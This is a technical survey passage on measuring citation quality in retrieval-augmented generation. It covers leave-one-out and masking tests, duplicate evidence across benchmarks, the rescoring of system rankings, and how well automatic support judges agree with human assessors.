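ContextCite produces scores, but a benchmark also needs a rule for when a citation counts as used. In ProvenAI, Faizan and Alharthi use leave-one-out to sort documents into four groups. Their software doesn't provide probabilities, so they remove a document, have the model write a new answer and compare the two. The influence of document *i* is

$$\phi_i = 0.8\,\Delta a_i + 0.2\,\Delta c_i$$

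where Δ*a<sub>i</sub>* is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of the words in the two answers, and Δ*c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity of their sets of citations. A document counts as influential if φ reaches a threshold.

| | Influence at or above the threshold | Influence below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Cited** | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| **Not cited** | Uncited influential | Low influence |

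The threshold is the median influence of the documents for that question, or a fixed minimum if the median is lower. About half the documents therefore count as influential. If all ten documents matter, the method still labels roughly half of them as not influential. It may also label half as influential when none matters much, unless their scores fall below the minimum.

Faizan and Alharthi did not run the influence test on the full dataset, so they can't say how common each label is. They report one example, a question about whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited both gold documents. The influence test labeled one of them as used and the other as a hallucinated citation. Among the uncited documents, it labeled seven as influential and one as having low influence.

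Eight of ten documents can score at or above the median only if several are tied. The average influence score was 0.97 out of a maximum of 1, so even the lowest score must have been at least about 0.65. Removing the document that received the "hallucinated" citation therefore changed most of the answer's wording or citations. When removing almost any document changes almost the whole answer, the measure probably depends more on how easily the model rephrases its answer than on where the answer came from.

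Faizan and Alharthi also prove that their measure can show that a document influenced the answer but cannot rule it out. If the model is nearly certain of each word, a changed answer implies a real change in its probabilities. But the probabilities can also shift without changing which word is most likely, and then the answer stays the same.

### When another passage states the same fact

Removal tests have a bigger problem if the input contains copies. Suppose a model writes "Net income was $12 million in 2025" with a probability of 0.95 when it has both P1 and P3, 0.93 when it has only one of them, and 0.05 when it has neither. Removing either passage alone lowers the log-probability by only 0.02, so leave-one-out would score both as unimportant, even though removing both lowers the log-probability by 2.94.

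ContextCite does better because it removes passages at random and sometimes removes both P1 and P3. With these probabilities, a linear model without the LASSO penalty gives each a weight of 2.9, whereas P1 would get 5.5 if P3 did not exist. The method finds both passages but splits the weight between them, so a fixed cut-off might still miss them.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much copies affect such tests in real documents. They selected 157 fact units from long PDFs. Of these, 59 had copies and 98 were controls whose key number or phrase appeared only in the gold region. For each unit with a copy on another page, the model received six pages, including the gold page and the page with the copy. They placed gray boxes over either the gold region alone or every instance they knew of, then asked the question again. For a model that reads only text, they replaced the lines with a marker.

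The table includes only questions the model answered correctly before masking. It shows the percentage of answers that stayed correct, and the last column gives the share that stayed correct when the gold region was masked but became incorrect when every instance was masked.

| Model | No copy, gold masked | Copy, gold masked | Copy, all masked | Survived only the gold mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
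| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.7 | 86.2 | 31.0 | 55.2 |
| InternVL3-8B | 20.4 | 76.9 | 30.8 | 46.2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.3 | 93.8 | 53.1 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 11.4 | 76.0 | 20.0 | 56.0 |

When the input contained another copy of the fact, a test that masked only the gold region would miss that the answer depends on the fact for 41% to 56% of correct answers. Random masks of the same total area changed only 3.7% to 10.1% of answers, so losing text at random does not explain this.

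The percentages rest on only 25 to 32 answers per model, and the researchers made sure that a copy was always present. Two models also failed a check that Yuan and colleagues had set in advance. At most 20% of the controls that a model could not answer without the document were supposed to survive masking of the gold region, but the rate was 20.4% for InternVL3 and 28.4% for GPT-6.1. In most of these cases, the search for copies had missed one that was still in the input, for example in a picture. Such answers survive both kinds of mask, so they make the effect of copies look smaller.

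ContextCite also split the credit in practice, as the calculation above predicts. Yuan and colleagues ran it on the text-only model with 128 random removals per question. The best-placed gold block ranked 2.7 on average without a copy and 13.0 with one. Gold blocks with copies received about a third of the usual score, but all instances of a block together received about as much as a gold block without copies. The rankings of individual blocks changed considerably between 64 and 128 removals, so Yuan and colleagues rely only on the averages.

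### Necessity, dependence and reading

Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse:

- *Region necessity* is whether the answer changes when one region is missing.
- *Fact dependence* is whether the answer changes when every instance of the fact is missing.
- *Source attribution* is which instance the model actually read.

In the example with P1 and P3, removing P1 shows that P1 is not necessary, but it does not show that the model answered from memory or that a citation to P1 is wrong. Wallat and colleagues' condition on altered information allows for this case, because the model may use different evidence and give the same answer.

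Removing both passages shows that the answer depends on the fact being in the input. This is strong evidence that the model didn't answer purely from memory, so it addresses the main worry about post-rationalization. But it doesn't show whether the model used P1, P3 or both. If the model used only P1 and cited P3, every removal could give the same result as if it had used only P3.

A researcher could change P3's figure to $13 million and leave P1 alone. If the model then wrote $13 million, the figure must have come from P3 in that run. But the two passages would contradict each other, and the model might handle contradictory passages differently from ones that agree. As with planting, the test changes the situation it is meant to explain.

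Confusing necessity with dependence can make a product worse. EVICT, a method Varun Kotte published in 2026, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if masking doesn't change it. Kotte lists duplicated evidence as a known failure case. Yuan and colleagues estimated the damage by masking the gold region as if the model had cited it. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rule would have withheld 86.2% of the correct answers to questions with copies of the evidence, compared with 15.7% for the controls. They could not test the rule properly on the model's own citations, because only 18% of the regions it cited overlapped an instance of the fact.

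### Benchmarks that find their gold by masking

Masking can also replace annotators when researchers build a benchmark. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, used it to label 295,554 questions about document pages. Software divides each page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and pictures. A model then calculates the perplexity of the reference answer, which is lower when the model finds the answer more likely. With *N* tokens *t<sub>k</sub>* in the answer and a page image *I*, the perplexity and the score of an element *E* are

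$$\rho_I = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P(t_k \mid t_{<k}, I)\right), \qquad \Delta_E = \log \rho_{I \setminus E} - \log \rho_I$$

where *I* \ *E* is the page with the element masked. This is leave-one-out, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The element with the highest score becomes the gold region. De Grandis and colleagues discard a question if that score is below 0.1, which corresponds to a fall of about a tenth in the typical token's probability, or if the runner-up is too close. They intend this filter to remove answers that appear in several places on the page.

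Human annotators checked 100 examples from each source dataset. For the MMLongBench-Doc examples, the filter raised the share of correct regions from 61.7% to 89.1% when a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL did the masking.

In a second check with InternVL2.5, a model from a different family, masking the gold region made the answer less likely in 88.9% of cases. Log-probability per token fell by an average of 0.71, compared with 0.18 for a random mask. Showing the model only the gold region made the answer slightly more likely than showing the whole page. The regions that remain are therefore usually both sufficient and important.

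The filter seems to achieve this partly by removing questions with copies. Yuan and colleagues compared the MMLongBench-Doc questions that stayed in the benchmark with their own annotations, and found that it kept 68% of the questions without copies but only 37% of those with them. They did not have the filtering logs, so they can't be sure the filter caused the difference. If it did, the benchmark mostly leaves out the questions on which scoring against a single gold region is least reliable.

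*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure for 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs. A language model first collects a package of evidence for each question. The software then masks one element of the package at a time, and an element counts as crucial if a strong model can no longer answer correctly without it. Ma and colleagues discard questions with no crucial element, which removes a question if its package contains a second copy of every fact the question needs. If the model sees only the package during this step, a copy elsewhere in the PDF would not affect the result, and the benchmark would not record that copy as valid evidence.

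The main score in CiteVQA gives credit only if both the answer and the cited region are right. Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview did best among 20 models, with 76.0 on this score and 86.1 for its answers alone. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 85.9 for its answers alone but only 17.5 on the main score. Ma and colleagues call this gap "attribution hallucination".

Neither benchmark tests what the evaluated model used. Both use masking to find the regions that *another* model needed, then compare the evaluated model's citations with those regions. A low score could mean that the model answered from memory, read a copy or could not give accurate coordinates for the right region. These are match scores whose gold comes from a causal test. (According to Yuan and colleagues, CiteVQA's overall score also accepts citations that are relevant in meaning, so a copy need not count as an error there.)

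### Masking every instance

Yuan and colleagues propose that any test of whether an answer depends on a fact should mask the whole equivalent evidence set, which consists of the fact's gold instances and strict copies. Most benchmarks don't list these sets, so the team built a tool to find them. A model reads the region under test and writes out the fact that region provides. The tool then searches for other blocks that contain the same key words or numbers or that closely match the fact. The model checks whether each block states the fact by itself, and the tool masks every block that passes, along with the original region.

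With these automatic masks, the three open models still gave 32% to 38% of their correct answers, compared with 76% to 86% when only the gold region was masked. The automatic masks closed 78% of the gap between masking only the gold region and masking every block that contained an annotated instance. Masking the same amount of unrelated text had little effect.

A simpler rule masks every block that contains a key word or number, without checking what the text means. It broke at least as many answers as the checked version but masked three times the area. Only 27% of its extra blocks contained copies, compared with 61% for the checked version. It also changed whether the model was right on 9.5% of the controls, compared with 3.3%. A number such as 41% can appear in many places with different meanings, so masking every block that contains it removes text the model may need for other reasons.

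The tool misses many copies. On the test questions, it found 47% of the annotated pages with copies, short of Yuan and colleagues' goal of 70%. Reviewers then confirmed ten more copies that the tool had found and the annotators had missed, which raised the figure to 55%. When the tool misses a copy, the answer can survive masking and look as if it came from memory. An answer that fails after careful masking is therefore better evidence that the model depended on the document than a surviving answer is that the model post-rationalized its citation.

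## How often non-gold citations are valid, and whether counting them changes rankings

Copies weaken both gold scoring and masking tests, but how much depends on how common they are. If few questions have a copy, or if models seldom cite copies, a gold list still gives nearly the right score. Yuan and colleagues checked both conditions on two benchmarks of illustrated documents, and tested whether counting copies changes the ranking of systems. They found copies for at least about a fifth of the questions, but most of the models' non-gold citations were not to copies.

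### An audit of 420 questions

Yuan and colleagues drew 220 questions from MMLongBench-Doc and 200 from MMDocRAG. For each one, Claude listed the facts the answer needs and looked for every passage, table or picture that states them. The researchers used 60 of the MMLongBench-Doc questions to work out the annotation rules and the other 160 as the test sample. Excluding questions that had no facts with a definite location left 154 test questions and 196 from MMDocRAG.

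Of the 154 test questions, 19.5% had a strict copy of at least one required fact outside the gold passages (95% confidence interval 14.0% to 26.4%). In 14.9%, every required fact had such a copy, so a model could support the whole answer without citing any gold passage. Copies were more common in MMDocRAG, where a search has narrowed the material to 15 relevant candidates. In 28.1% of its questions, a non-gold candidate supplied a required fact by itself.

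The rate was much higher on the 60 practice questions, at 42.6%, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap (p = 0.002). The practice questions may have been labeled more generously, or the documents may have differed. Yuan and colleagues take their estimate from the test sample.

Because a language model did the labeling, two people independently relabeled 60 questions without seeing Claude's labels. Half of the questions came from each benchmark, and Claude had found copies for half of those. The reviewers agreed closely with each other (Cohen's kappa was 0.93 on both benchmarks). They confirmed all 15 of Claude's positive labels on MMLongBench-Doc and 13 of 15 on MMDocRAG, where they judged the other two to be loose copies. But on each benchmark, they both found copies for 2 of the 15 questions that Claude had labeled copy-free. If *r* is the original rate, *c* the share of positive labels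 that the reviewers confirmed, and *m* the share of copy-free labels that they overturned, then

$$\text{corrected rate} = rc + (1 - r)m$$

This gives 30.2% for MMLongBench-Doc (0.195 × 1 + 0.805 × 0.133) and 33.9% for MMDocRAG. Averaging the two reviewers' separate findings, instead of counting only copies that both found, raises the rates to 32.9% and 36.3%.

These corrections are rough because *m* was estimated from only 15 questions per benchmark. Its confidence interval runs from 3.7% to 37.9%, which alone would put the corrected rate for MMLongBench-Doc between about 22% and 50%. About a third is a reasonable guess, and a rate well below a fifth is unlikely.

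The audit also found clear errors in the gold lists. In 12 of the 220 MMLongBench-Doc questions, the gold pages were wrong, often because an annotator had confused printed page numbers with positions in the PDF. In 9 of the 196 MMDocRAG questions, one of the required facts appeared only in non-gold candidates, so a model can't fully support its answer without losing points for precision.

### Where copies occur

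The averages conceal large differences between types of document. The table combines the practice and test questions from MMLongBench-Doc.

| Document type | Questions with a strict copy |
|---|---|
| Financial reports | 14 of 26 (54%) |
| Administrative and industry files | 4 of 13 (31%) |
| Research reports | 15 of 54 (28%) |
| Academic papers | 10 of 38 (26%) |
| Brochures | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Guidebooks | 5 of 31 (16%) |
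| Tutorials and workshops | 1 of 24 (4%) |

Financial reports repeat many of their numbers, while tutorial slides rarely repeat anything. The rate also varies with the type of evidence. Only 4% of questions about a single figure had a copy of their evidence, compared with 18% to 24% of questions about text, tables or charts. The counts are small, but the rate for financial reports is also high in the test sample alone (9 of 17).

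Cho and Lee found a similar pattern in text collections. They measured redundancy as the share of facts that also appear in another passage, which was 63.2% for company filings, 49.7% for patents, 25.1% for US law and 1.4% for Wikipedia. These rates can't be compared directly with those of Yuan and colleagues, who count questions rather than facts. The filings also come from only six technology companies over two years, and a company's annual report tends to repeat much of the previous one. A wider sample of companies might be less redundant.

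Similar passages don't always repeat the same facts. The legal passages resembled one another most, with an average cosine similarity of 40.7%, compared with 35.1% for the filings, but they repeated facts less than half as often as the filings did. A non-gold passage that resembles the gold one is therefore probably more likely to be a distractor in a legal collection than in company filings.

The low rate for Wikipedia matters because many benchmarks use Wikipedia, including HotpotQA, FEVER and KILT. An encyclopedia is meant to cover each subject in one article, so a gold list with one page per fact is closer to complete there than in a company's filings. A scoring rule that works well on HotpotQA can therefore penalize many valid citations when a bank applies it to annual reports.

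Even for Wikipedia, 1.4% is probably too low. Cho and Lee used a random sample of about 3,200 passages, and a random sample often includes an article about a band but leaves out the one about its singer. When the FEVER and KILT teams searched the whole encyclopedia, they found plenty of evidence overlooked by their first annotators.

### What models cite outside the gold set

A copy affects a citation score only if a model cites it. Yuan and colleagues examined 91 systems' answers to the MMDocRAG questions. Of the citations that the original metric counted as wrong, 11.4% were to strict copies, or 19.1% if loose copies are included. At least four out of five non-gold citations were therefore not valid substitutes for the gold passages, so a benchmark would make a much larger error by accepting them all than by rejecting them all.

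Some of the remaining citations may still have supported the sentences they followed, because a passage does not count as a copy if it supports an extra remark or establishes a fact only in combination with others.

Of the non-gold passages that at least half of the systems cited, 30% were valid evidence, compared with only 0.4% of those that fewer than a quarter cited. Benchmark organizers could therefore find many of the missing copies by starting with the non-gold passages that many systems cited.

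Gold scoring was much less reliable at identifying omissions. Of the gold passages that the original metric counted as missed, 29.3% stated only facts that the model's other citations already covered. Another 31.0% were contextual gold passages, such as captions, that stated no required fact. Only about 40% of the apparent omissions left a required fact without evidence.

There is less evidence from text alone. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, trained models to cite documents by title from memory. For short answers, they compared each citation with a single gold document and warned that this might underestimate accuracy. In an appendix, they measured the effect on RepliQA, a set of questions about invented documents. GPT-4.1 classified 7% of examples as citing a non-gold document that supported the model's answer.

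The 7% is a share of all examples, so these citations make up a larger share of the apparent errors. Huang and colleagues report a citation precision of 46.7% for a model trained on RepliQA with the same method. If the 7% applies to that model, about 13% of its apparent errors were valid citations, and counting them would raise its precision to about 54%. The 13% is close to the 11.4% for MMDocRAG, although a single model judged support and the documents were written for the benchmark.

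Many of the other mismatches were probably real errors. For example, when asked how Boston was dealing with unequal access to communications technology, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure", whose title fits the topic but whose text does not support the answer.

Some benchmark teams have found few omissions in their own labels. *MRMR* (2025), a benchmark for finding documents that contain text and images, includes a human check of 120 highly ranked documents for its knowledge questions. Three (2.5%) were relevant but labeled irrelevant. For its theorem questions, the figure was 3.3%. These are shares of all the documents checked, including those correctly labeled relevant, so the error rate among documents labeled irrelevant is higher.

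Studies also differ in what they count as an omission. In *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of long documents, reviewers sorted unlisted pages by whether they contained indispensable evidence, duplicated the listed evidence, were merely related or did not support the answer. Only pages with indispensable evidence counted as omissions, and these were rare. This is a sensible test of whether the listed evidence is enough to answer the question, but a list that passes can still be incomplete for scoring citations, because a model that cites a duplicate page loses points under gold scoring.

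Training can also increase the number of valid non-gold citations. *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) describes a model that learned to quote more of the evidence in a document. On 597 questions, it cited more regions after training, and the judged relevance of its citations rose from 52.3 to 60.1. Relevance should have fallen if the extra citations had been irrelevant. The averages don't show how many of the extra regions would establish a claim by themselves.

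### Rescoring 91 systems

Yuan and colleagues also rescored the 91 systems on their 200 questions using variants A, C and R of gold citation F1. Variant A accepts copies, C also stops counting a gold passage as missed when other citations cover its facts, and R measures recall by fact. They compared each new ranking with the original using Kendall's tau.

| Scoring rule | Mean F1 | Kendall's tau | Top system |
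|---|---|---|---|
| Gold citation F1 | .533 | – | GPT-4.1 |
| Variant A | .552 | .966 | GPT-4.1 |
| Variant C | .601 | .878 | GPT-4.1 |
| Variant R | .627 | .818 | Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned |

The overall tau of .878 understates how much the order of the better systems changed, because it includes many comparisons between good systems and very weak ones. Among the 65 systems with an original F1 of at least 0.5, variant C reversed the order of 238 of the 2,080 pairs, or 11.4% (which matches the share of strict copies only by coincidence). Among the 34 systems above 0.6, it reversed 18.4%. About two-fifths of the 238 pairs had been within 0.01 of each other, so their original order meant little, but the rest had been further apart.

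Some systems moved a long way. "Fine-tuned" in the next table means that MMDocRAG's creators had trained the model for the task.

| System | Original F1 (rank) | Variant C (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, with images | .736 (1) | .790 (1) |
| Qwen2.5-72B, fine-tuned | .663 (5) | .785 (2) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with images | .646 (9) | .697 (19) |
| GPT-4.1-mini, with images | .645 (10) | .695 (21) |
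| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | .629 (20) | .765 (4) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | .608 (30) | .708 (9) |

All six scores rose, and the two systems that lost places gained less than their rivals. GPT-4.1 stayed first, but its lead over the next system shrank from 0.054 to 0.005. It clearly beat the fine-tuned Qwen model under the original metric, but the two nearly tied under variant C.

The systems that gained the most cite few passages. The fine-tuned Qwen models cite 1.5 to 2.0 per question, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1-mini cite 4.7 and 5.1. The original metric favors long lists of citations because gold passages repeat one another in 45.9% of the questions.

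Suppose an answer needs two facts and the gold list contains two passages for each. A model that cites one passage per fact has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A model that cites all four passages and an irrelevant fifth has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.89. The second model ranks higher, although the first gave the reader everything needed and nothing else. Variant C raises the first model's score to 1 and leaves the second's at 0.89.

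This explains why variant A, which still requires a model to cite every gold passage, barely changed the ranking. Most of the reordering in variant C comes from dropping that requirement. On this benchmark, then, defenders of gold scoring are largely right that accepting copies doesn't change the ranking. The larger problem for them is that gold scoring requires redundant citations.

The reversals don't prove that variant C gives the better ranking, since nobody asked people to rank the systems by citation quality. The fine-tuned models had trained on MMDocRAG, so they may not cite as sparingly on other data.

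The size of the change depends somewhat on who labels the copies. The share of reversed pairs fell from 11.4% to 10.2% when Yuan and colleagues used the human reviewers' judgments for the 30 MMDocRAG questions those reviewers had checked. When they replaced Claude's labels with those of two small open models, the share was 2.9% with one and 8.6% with the other.

### Search results

Copies also affect scores for the search components that supply passages to the model. Yuan and colleagues tested four of them on MMLongBench-Doc. BM25, which matches words, and E5, which compares embeddings, use the text of each page, while ColPali and ColQwen2 use page images. For the 46 questions with a strict copy on another page, the table shows how often the top-ranked page contained the evidence.

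| Search component | Gold page only (%) | Gold page or copy (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 19.6 | 43.5 | 23.9 |
| E5 | 19.6 | 39.1 | 19.6 |
| ColPali | 37.0 | 54.3 | 17.4 |
| ColQwen2 | 43.5 | 56.5 | 13.0 |

Gold scoring lowered the scores of text-based components more, perhaps because the gold evidence is often a chart and the copy is a sentence that restates it. When copies were accepted, ColQwen2 stayed ahead of BM25, but its lead fell from 24 points to 13. Across all 208 questions, most of which have no copy on another page, accepting copies added 3 to 5 points. Correcting the benchmark's wrong page labels added more, 5 to 10 points.

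For text alone, Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) studied how often search results without a gold document still contain the answer in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*. They ran four search methods on 858 questions from multi-turn conversations and kept the top five documents for each question. When none of the five was a gold document, the language model phi-4 judged whether they still supported the reference answer. The last column is the product of the first two.

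| Search method | No gold document found (%) | Answer present anyway (%) | Share of all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, latest question only | 72 | 28 | 20 |
| BM25 with earlier conversation | 35 | 45 | 16 |
| Combination of expanded queries | 23 | 68 | 16 |
| Same, with embeddings | 18 | 72 | 13 |

As search improves, a larger share of the results without a gold document still contain the answer, reaching nearly three-quarters with the best method. But results without a gold document also become rarer, so the share of all questions with a wrong label falls from 20% with the weakest method to 13% with the strongest. Counting the mislabeled results as successes would raise the weakest method's success rate from 28% to about 49% and the strongest's from 82% to about 95%. The gap would shrink, as it did between BM25 and ColQwen2, but the order would stay the same.

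Phi-4's judgments may be too generous, so Kochergin and Konovalov also counted near-verbatim copies of gold documents, a check that needs no judge. These copies appeared in 1.6% of the results without gold for the weakest method and in up to 16.4% for the better ones. In one example, a user asks why glucose meters respond to glucose but not to other sugars. One retrieved document explains that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose. The gold document contains the same passage word for word, but the benchmark labels the retrieved document irrelevant.

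Such labels often come from how a benchmark collects its distractors. For the combined queries, 41% of the overlooked answers were in documents collected as distractors for the same question.

The problem also appeared on MTRAG, where people had judged which passages were relevant. Among results without gold, the share that really lacked the answer fell from 72% to 50% as search improved, excluding results that partly supported the answer. These experiments test what a search returns, and a model that receives a copy may still cite something else.

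### What would settle the dispute

Many researchers who score against a single reference describe their results as lower bounds. *ConRAG* (2026), which tests how well systems trace connections between two people, places or things, describes its scores this way because several valid chains can link the same pair. A lower bound is enough to show that a system works, but comparing two systems also requires knowing that both scores fall short of the true values by similar amounts. Nobody seems to have measured this well for citations in plain text.

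No study has yet repeated Yuan and colleagues' audit on text-only benchmarks with human labels and citations from current models. Each of these changes could alter the result. In MMDocRAG, at least 63% of the valid non-gold citations crossed between text and images. Plain text has no charts to restate, so copies of the gold evidence could be rarer there, although Cho and Lee's figures for company filings suggest that some text collections have more.

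The results could also differ for newer models. The best-known systems among the 91, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025. If their successors cite fewer irrelevant passages, copies will make up a larger share of their non-gold citations, just as overlooked answers made up a larger share of the apparent failures when search improved.

Human labeling would be feasible at this scale. Checking every candidate passage against every fact in the 200 MMDocRAG questions takes about 5,600 judgments, roughly six times as many as each reviewer made for the 30 questions in the check. A sample of 400 questions would measure a rate of about 20% to within four percentage points.

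The same people should also judge each system's non-gold citations separately. Developers can safely keep using gold scores to compare systems only if a similar share of each system's non-gold citations are valid, and if most pairs of systems that switch order when valid non-gold citations are counted had nearly equal scores.

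## How reliable automatic judges of support are

Support scoring needs a judge that can tell P3 from P4, though it doesn't need a list of copies. The judge gives answer B full marks if it accepts P4 as evidence for net income, and it makes the same mistake as the gold list if it rejects P3 because the chairman wrote "profit after tax" instead of "net income". Researchers measure these errors by having people label the same citations. But people make mistakes too, so a disagreement doesn't always mean the automatic judge was wrong.

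### ALCE's entailment model

In 2023, Gao and colleagues compared ALCE's entailment model, TRUE, with paid workers on 100 examples from ASQA and ELI5. For recall, the workers saw a statement with all its citations and decided whether they together fully supported it. For precision, the workers saw one citation at a time and could also answer that it partially supported the statement.

TRUE's judgments matched the workers' in 85.1% of cases for recall (Cohen's kappa 0.698) and 77.6% for precision (kappa 0.525). On recall, TRUE flagged 82.3% of the statements whose citations the workers considered insufficient, and the workers agreed with 84.2% of those flags overall. Misses and false alarms were therefore nearly equal in number, and the average scores were close. For ChatGPT's answers to ASQA questions, average recall was 75.3 according to TRUE and 74.7 according to the workers.

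When TRUE misjudged precision, it tended to be too strict. The workers accepted about a third of the citations it flagged as irrelevant. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to recognize partial support.

A judge's errors no longer cancel out when the judge also selects the answers. Choosing the best of ChatGPT's four answers by TRUE's recall score raised recall on ASQA by 8.6 points as measured by TRUE, but by 4.6 points as measured by the workers. Nearly half of the improvement TRUE measured therefore came from picking answers it overrated. On ELI5, as reported earlier, most of the improvement was real. Reinforcement learning with such a judge as the reward selects among far more than four answers, so it could favor overrated answers even more.

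### People and GPT-4o at TREC

The 2024 TREC study by Thakur and colleagues is much larger, with 10,907 human labels. For 22 topics, assessors graded each citation from scratch. For the other 14, they saw GPT-4o's grade first and could change it. The table shows how often people and GPT-4o gave each grade.

| | Full support (%) | Partial (%) | None (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, from scratch | 40.8 | 24.5 | 34.7 |
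| GPT-4o, same citations | 46.1 | 35.9 | 18.0 |
| People, editing GPT-4o's grades | 43.5 | 25.8 | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o, same citations | 49.1 | 31.9 | 19.0 |

For the citations graded from scratch, the 56% exact agreement mentioned earlier corresponds to a weak kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient than the assessors. With the track's weights of 1, 0.5 and 0, its average grade was 0.64 and theirs was 0.53. The leniency showed most clearly in the 15.1% of all citations that GPT-4o graded as partial support and the assessor graded as no support.

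Thakur and colleagues had an independent judge grade from scratch 537 of the citations on which GPT-4o and the human assessor disagreed. On topics that the assessors had also graded from scratch, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time (kappa 0.29) and with the assessor 31% of the time (kappa −0.03). On the other topics, the judge agreed with GPT-4o 52% of the time (kappa 0.27) and with the assessor 37% of the time (kappa 0.07). These kappas are low partly because the sample contains only disagreements, so they don't measure agreement in general.

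If the independent judge was always right, and GPT-4o and the assessors were right whenever they agreed, then GPT-4o graded about 78% of the first group of citations correctly and the assessors about 70%. Both assumptions are optimistic, and one person decided the disputed cases. Still, GPT-4o probably seemed lenient in some cases because the assessors had overlooked support in the passage. For example, one passage says that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated and calls the romance "perfectly age-appropriate", but the assessor marked a sentence saying exactly that as unsupported. Assessors also sometimes accepted claims that the passage didn't mention, perhaps because they already knew them to be true.

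GPT-4o made different mistakes. It failed to distinguish police from security specialists, overlooked details at the end of a sentence, and rated passages as partial support when they only shared a theme with the claim. On the disputed citations, a second model, Llama 3.1 405B, agreed with GPT-4o much more than with the assessors (for the from-scratch topics, kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the assessors). This agreement doesn't confirm that GPT-4o was right, because two language models may make the same mistakes.

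Exact agreement rose to 72% when assessors saw GPT-4o's grade first. The grade may have helped them notice text they would have missed, or they may have accepted grades they wouldn't have chosen on their own. They still rejected what they saw as gross errors. In both conditions, about 6% of all citations received a grade of full support from GPT-4o and no support from the assessor. All other disagreements fell from 38% to 22% of citations, and most of these involve a partial grade, where a suggestion is easiest to accept. The two conditions used different topics, so the increase can't be attributed to anchoring alone. A cleaner experiment would have two groups of people grade the same citations, with only one group seeing GPT-4o's grades.

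### Why rankings can survive

Despite the weak agreement on single citations, people and GPT-4o ranked the submissions similarly, with a Kendall's tau above 0.79. One reason is that each submission's score averages about 150 grades made from scratch, so random errors largely cancel out. Another is that, as with gold lists, a bias that affects every system equally doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose a share *p* of a system's citations are good. If a judge accepts good citations at a rate *t* and bad ones at a rate *f*, it will report a score of

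$$m = tp + f(1-p)$$

*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) gives realistic accuracy figures for an automatic judge on a task with documents in several languages. The organizers used GPT-5 Mini to fill in 7,961 missing support labels and tested it on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs that people had judged. The model's precision was 0.815 and its recall was 0.814. If half of the pairs in the sample were supported, it accepted 81.4% of the good citations and 18.5% of the bad ones.

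With these rates, a system whose citations are 90% good scores 0.75, and one whose citations are 80% good scores 0.69. The ranking is correct, but the gap shrinks from ten points to about six. The judge underrates both systems, but it would overrate a system with only 20% good citations, scoring it 0.31.

The order can change if the systems make different kinds of errors. Suppose the weaker system's bad citations are mostly distractors like P4, and the judge accepts 60% of them. The weaker system's score then rises to 0.77, above the better system's. A high tau across many submissions doesn't rule this out for a particular pair of systems.

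A tau of 0.79 also means that about 10% of pairs of systems switch places. Replacing gold citation F1 with variant C on MMDocRAG gave a tau of 0.878, which means about 6% of pairs switched. The systems and tasks differ, and some of the switches at TREC reflect noise in the human grades, but changing the judge can evidently affect a ranking as much as correcting the gold list.

### Newer judges

GPT-4o came out in 2024, and several checks published in 2026 report much closer agreement between automatic judges and people. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) studied clinical claims backed by word-for-word quotations. Two annotators graded 70 claims with their quotations on a three-level scale. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, matched one annotator on 91.4% of them and the other on 88.6% (kappa 0.86 and 0.81), while the annotators matched each other on 91.4%. In all 14 disagreements with the judge,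 the annotator gave the higher grade, so this judge was stricter than the annotators, unlike GPT-4o at TREC.

Much of the difference from TREC must come from the tasks and the quality of the human labels rather than from a better model, because GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, also agreed closely with people in *Verified Misguidance* (2026). Its kappas with the majority of three annotators were 0.79 to 0.88 on five citation classification tasks. A short quotation leaves less to overlook than a passage of up to 1,000 characters, and a majority of three people makes fewer careless mistakes than one assessor.

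Agreement is lower for claims from long research reports. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), 15 researchers checked 80 claims and their citations. A language model agreed with the researchers on full support for 69% of the claims, and on the support from individual citations in 75% of cases. In 85% of the disagreements about full support, or about 21 of the 80 claims, the model accepted the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not. This is a large number of errors that inflate a system's score. When the claims from one system were excluded because they were hard to interpret, agreement rose to 75% on full support and 81% on individual citations.

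Measured agreement between a judge and a person can depend as much on the annotator as on the judge. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast with two people who labeled separate samples of about 100 claims each. All three judges agreed with one annotator on 90% to 95% of claims and with the other on 80% to 90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstated claims more strictly.

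Automatic judges make larger errors on harder examples. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, tested eight judges on 624 claims with citations. They had deliberately altered about 60% of the claims or their sources. In one example, the claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum, but the cited calculus textbook, though on the right topic, describes it as an infinite one. Only 18.4% of the citations gave factual support.

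The eight judges' F1 scores on factual support ranged from 0.65 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.6, and their kappa from 0.58 to 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 costs about 50 times as much per decision. Leung and colleagues call the judges statistically indistinguishable because their confidence intervals overlap, but all eight judged the same citations, so a paired comparison might still find a difference.

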